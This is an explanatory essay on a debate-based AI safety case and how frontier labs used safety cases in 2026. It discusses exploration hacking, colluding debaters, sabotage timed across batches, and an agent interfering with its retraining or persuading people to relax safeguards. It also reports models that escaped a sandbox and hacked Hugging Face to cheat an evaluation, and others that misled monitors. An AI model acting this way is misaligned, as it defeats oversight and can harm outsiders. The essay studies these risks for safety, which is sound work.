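*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which safety-critical industries developed, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, each batch of the research agent's work in the offline data center lasts perhaps 12 hours, replaces one or two weeks of human work and ends in something like a research paper. The questions exclude value judgments, partly because people are less likely to be systematically wrong about other questions.

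The safety case combines four claims that cover different senses of "worst case".

| Claim | Sense it covers | What low stakes remove | What high stakes would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Training outcomes, for the run that actually took place | Nothing, since the claim is about training | The same evidence, perhaps extended to find inputs on which the model would behave differently |
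| 2. Good play means mostly correct answers | Every policy pair close to equilibrium, averaged over questions | The need for a right answer to every question | Evidence that the remaining errors are harmless |
| 3. The error rate stays low in deployment | Changing inputs, averaged over time | The need to prevent errors before they happen | A guarantee that the model doesn't merely pretend to be aligned until deployment |
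| 4. The setting tolerates that error rate | The worst consequence of each error | The possibility that a few errors cause a disaster | A different argument, because this claim is then false |

The first claim concerns a single training run. A developer who gets an unlucky result can train again, so it is enough to show that the system at hand plays close to its best. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that good players exist with a realistic amount of computation, and then a sign that training has settled, such as diminishing returns. That would establish a local equilibrium, where small changes to a player's strategy no longer help. Getting from there to a global equilibrium is harder. To support this step, they point out that simplified versions of such games, with every strategy listed in a table, are quick to solve, but they acknowledge that debate isn't one of these. They regard exploration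 hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would reinforce, as the main remaining danger, but call this "mostly a hunch".

When UK AISI posted the safety case online, a commenter doubted that it could lead to "worst case guarantees". The commenter's example was a model that knows a password people could check. A password of 12 random letters and digits has more than $10^{21}$ possibilities, so training would never find it by chance, and it would look as if no reward were left to gain. Ruling this out for every secret would require a way to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, which the commenter considered almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. But the commenter thought that handling some cases, at some levels of ability, was very doable.

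This objection is strong against a guarantee that covers every possible strategy. A weaker guarantee could be enough for the safety case, which needs to rule out only the hidden strategies that would change who wins debates. One author made a similar point about debaters who secretly cooperate. A debater who stays silent about a flaw gives up reward, so evidence that little reward is left to find is also evidence against such cooperation. The author added that nobody knows yet whether any of the proposed ways to get this evidence will work.

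The second claim covers every pair of policies close to equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues support it by comparing debate with a slow procedure $M$ that would expand every argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about every branch. Since training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, debate reproduces $M$ with small disturbances. They claim that for most tasks, every slightly disturbed version of $M$ gives a true answer.

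The order of "most" and "every" matters here. Suppose there are 100 tasks and 100 possible disturbances, and each disturbance makes a different task come out wrong. Then for every disturbance, 99% of tasks come out right. But every task fails under some disturbance, so a model that could choose the disturbance could make any task fail. Buhl and colleagues need the stronger statement, that on most tasks every disturbance is harmless, and they left the space for evidence of it blank. The later theorem about prover-estimator debate deals with the same problem by assuming that arguments are stable.

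The claim also depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that people's systematic errors are limited, and that a model simulating those people adds few of its own. They suggest trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known, but admit they don't know how low the error rate needs to be.

A commenter raised a harder problem, that debaters could lead judges to questions unlike any they had considered. One of the authors replied that Newtonian physics is wrong at extreme speeds and sizes, but people know the range in which they have tested it. Similarly, a debater could argue that a question lies outside the tested range, and the system would then give no answer. The commenter replied that in philosophy nobody can formally describe the range in which a theory is right. On this view, a limit on judge errors is useful only if the judges or the debaters can recognize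 where it stops applying.

The third claim relies on online training. Every answer and action in deployment goes through a debate, and every $k$ steps the developer retrains the system on the results. Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit on the total loss of the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium. The first term is the low-stakes bound given earlier, or the cost of adapting, and the second is the cost of errors that debate doesn't correct. In the earlier example with one-dollar decisions and a delay of 100, the first term came to 10 cents a decision after a million decisions. If $\varepsilon'$ is 1%, the second adds 1 cent. After ten billion decisions the first has fallen to 0.1 cents, but the second is still 1 cent.

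The fourth claim is necessary because debate doesn't catch every error. Buhl and colleagues argue that even if each missed error did as much harm as it could, sabotaging a research paper would take some number $Z$ of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low to produce that many in one batch of work.

This last step is sensitive to the merging described above. Suppose a batch has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The average batch then contains two. If errors fall at random, about one batch in 20,000 contains 10 or more. If the agent decides when to err, it can behave perfectly in four batches out of five and take 10 bad actions in the fifth, and its average error rate is still 0.1%. In general, the share of batches with at least $Z$ bad actions can be as high as

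$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{Z},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions in a batch. With an error rate of one in a million, that is still one batch in 5,000.

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument works only if batches can't coordinate, and they reset the data center partly to prevent this. They also mention that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. A fixed rule, such as sabotaging only papers about monitoring, would be enough. So the fourth claim needs a limit on errors in each batch, or a value of $\varepsilon n/Z$ so small that even deliberately timed errors are tolerable.

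Replying to a commenter, one author called the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch. The author was especially worried that the safeguards might not last, because the agent could interfere with its own retraining or persuade people to relax them. Online training could also make the agent more capable, so it might need fewer bad actions to commit sabotage.

### What would be left in a high-stakes setting

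Buhl and colleagues say that the third and fourth claims fail when a few errors can cause great harm. One of their two ideas for extending the case is to apply the training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. If a system proposes 20 actions and each is harmful with probability 1%, independently, the chance that all 20 are harmful is $10^{-40}$. But if the system has recognized this decision as its opportunity to cause harm, all 20 may be harmful. UK AISI's suggestion of averaging many outputs, so that no single response decides anything, has the same limitation. Buhl and colleagues say that training on candidate actions might repair the third claim but wouldn't completely repair the fourth.

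Their other idea is to reuse the evidence for the first two claims. To detect exploration hacking, a developer may need a method for finding "bad contexts", circumstances in which the model would behave differently. The same method could supply realistic dangerous inputs for training. This would provide a policy that is good even on a distribution of only dangerous inputs, which the exchange in the three-question example requires. The approach depends on the method finding the contexts that matter, and on judges who can label them.

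They also argue that if a theorem shows an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, people should put significant weight on the model being broadly aligned, or at least not dangerously misaligned. Here a claim about training outcomes stands in for a claim about inputs. The reasoning is sensible if training rarely produces policies that are honest on almost all inputs and treacherous on a few. But it gives only a probability, which the theorem doesn't establish, rather than a guarantee.

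People also disagree about how long the low-stakes assumption could remain true. The safety case assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman. One commenter expected almost no usable time between AI capable enough to help with alignment research and AI that is radically superhuman. The author who replied was more optimistic and expected a period in which control measures handle the cruder risks while debate catches subtler sabotage.

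### Safety cases at the laboratories in late 2026

When Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch in 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future systems that cross capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

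The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but only during reinforcement learning, not in deployment. They recommend tracking whether models recognize tests and setting thresholds that would block a run, which directly addresses the problem of a policy that chooses when to fail. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any of them should be able to veto the run, and that training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

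OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on security and sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Most of this supports the fourth claim of the debate safety case by limiting the damage an error can do. The attempts to break out are a search for the worst input to the containment system, and the search can miss it.

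OpenAI had reason to be cautious about that claim. In July 2026, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. The debate sketch raises the concern that the safeguards keeping the stakes low might fail, as they did here. Once they fail, a bound on the average error rate is of little use, because individual actions can seriously harm outsiders.

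IBTimes UK also relays an Axios report that some unreleased models gave misleading explanations intended to satisfy human monitors. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the account includes no rates, so it is weak evidence about how common this is. If the report is accurate, these models were already causing judge errors rather than waiting for them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The debate sketch is consistent with that statement, since its argument for low stakes relies on the offline data center, the resets and the continued training as well as on internal use.

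Outsiders can check little of this. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of their safety testing themselves. Shortly afterwards, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. They left open who would enforce the limits. They prefer to set the limits by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

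Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They therefore propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as confidence in safety methods grows. Buhl and colleagues had to assume that their system isn't extremely superhuman. A limit of this kind, if enforced, would make that assumption true.
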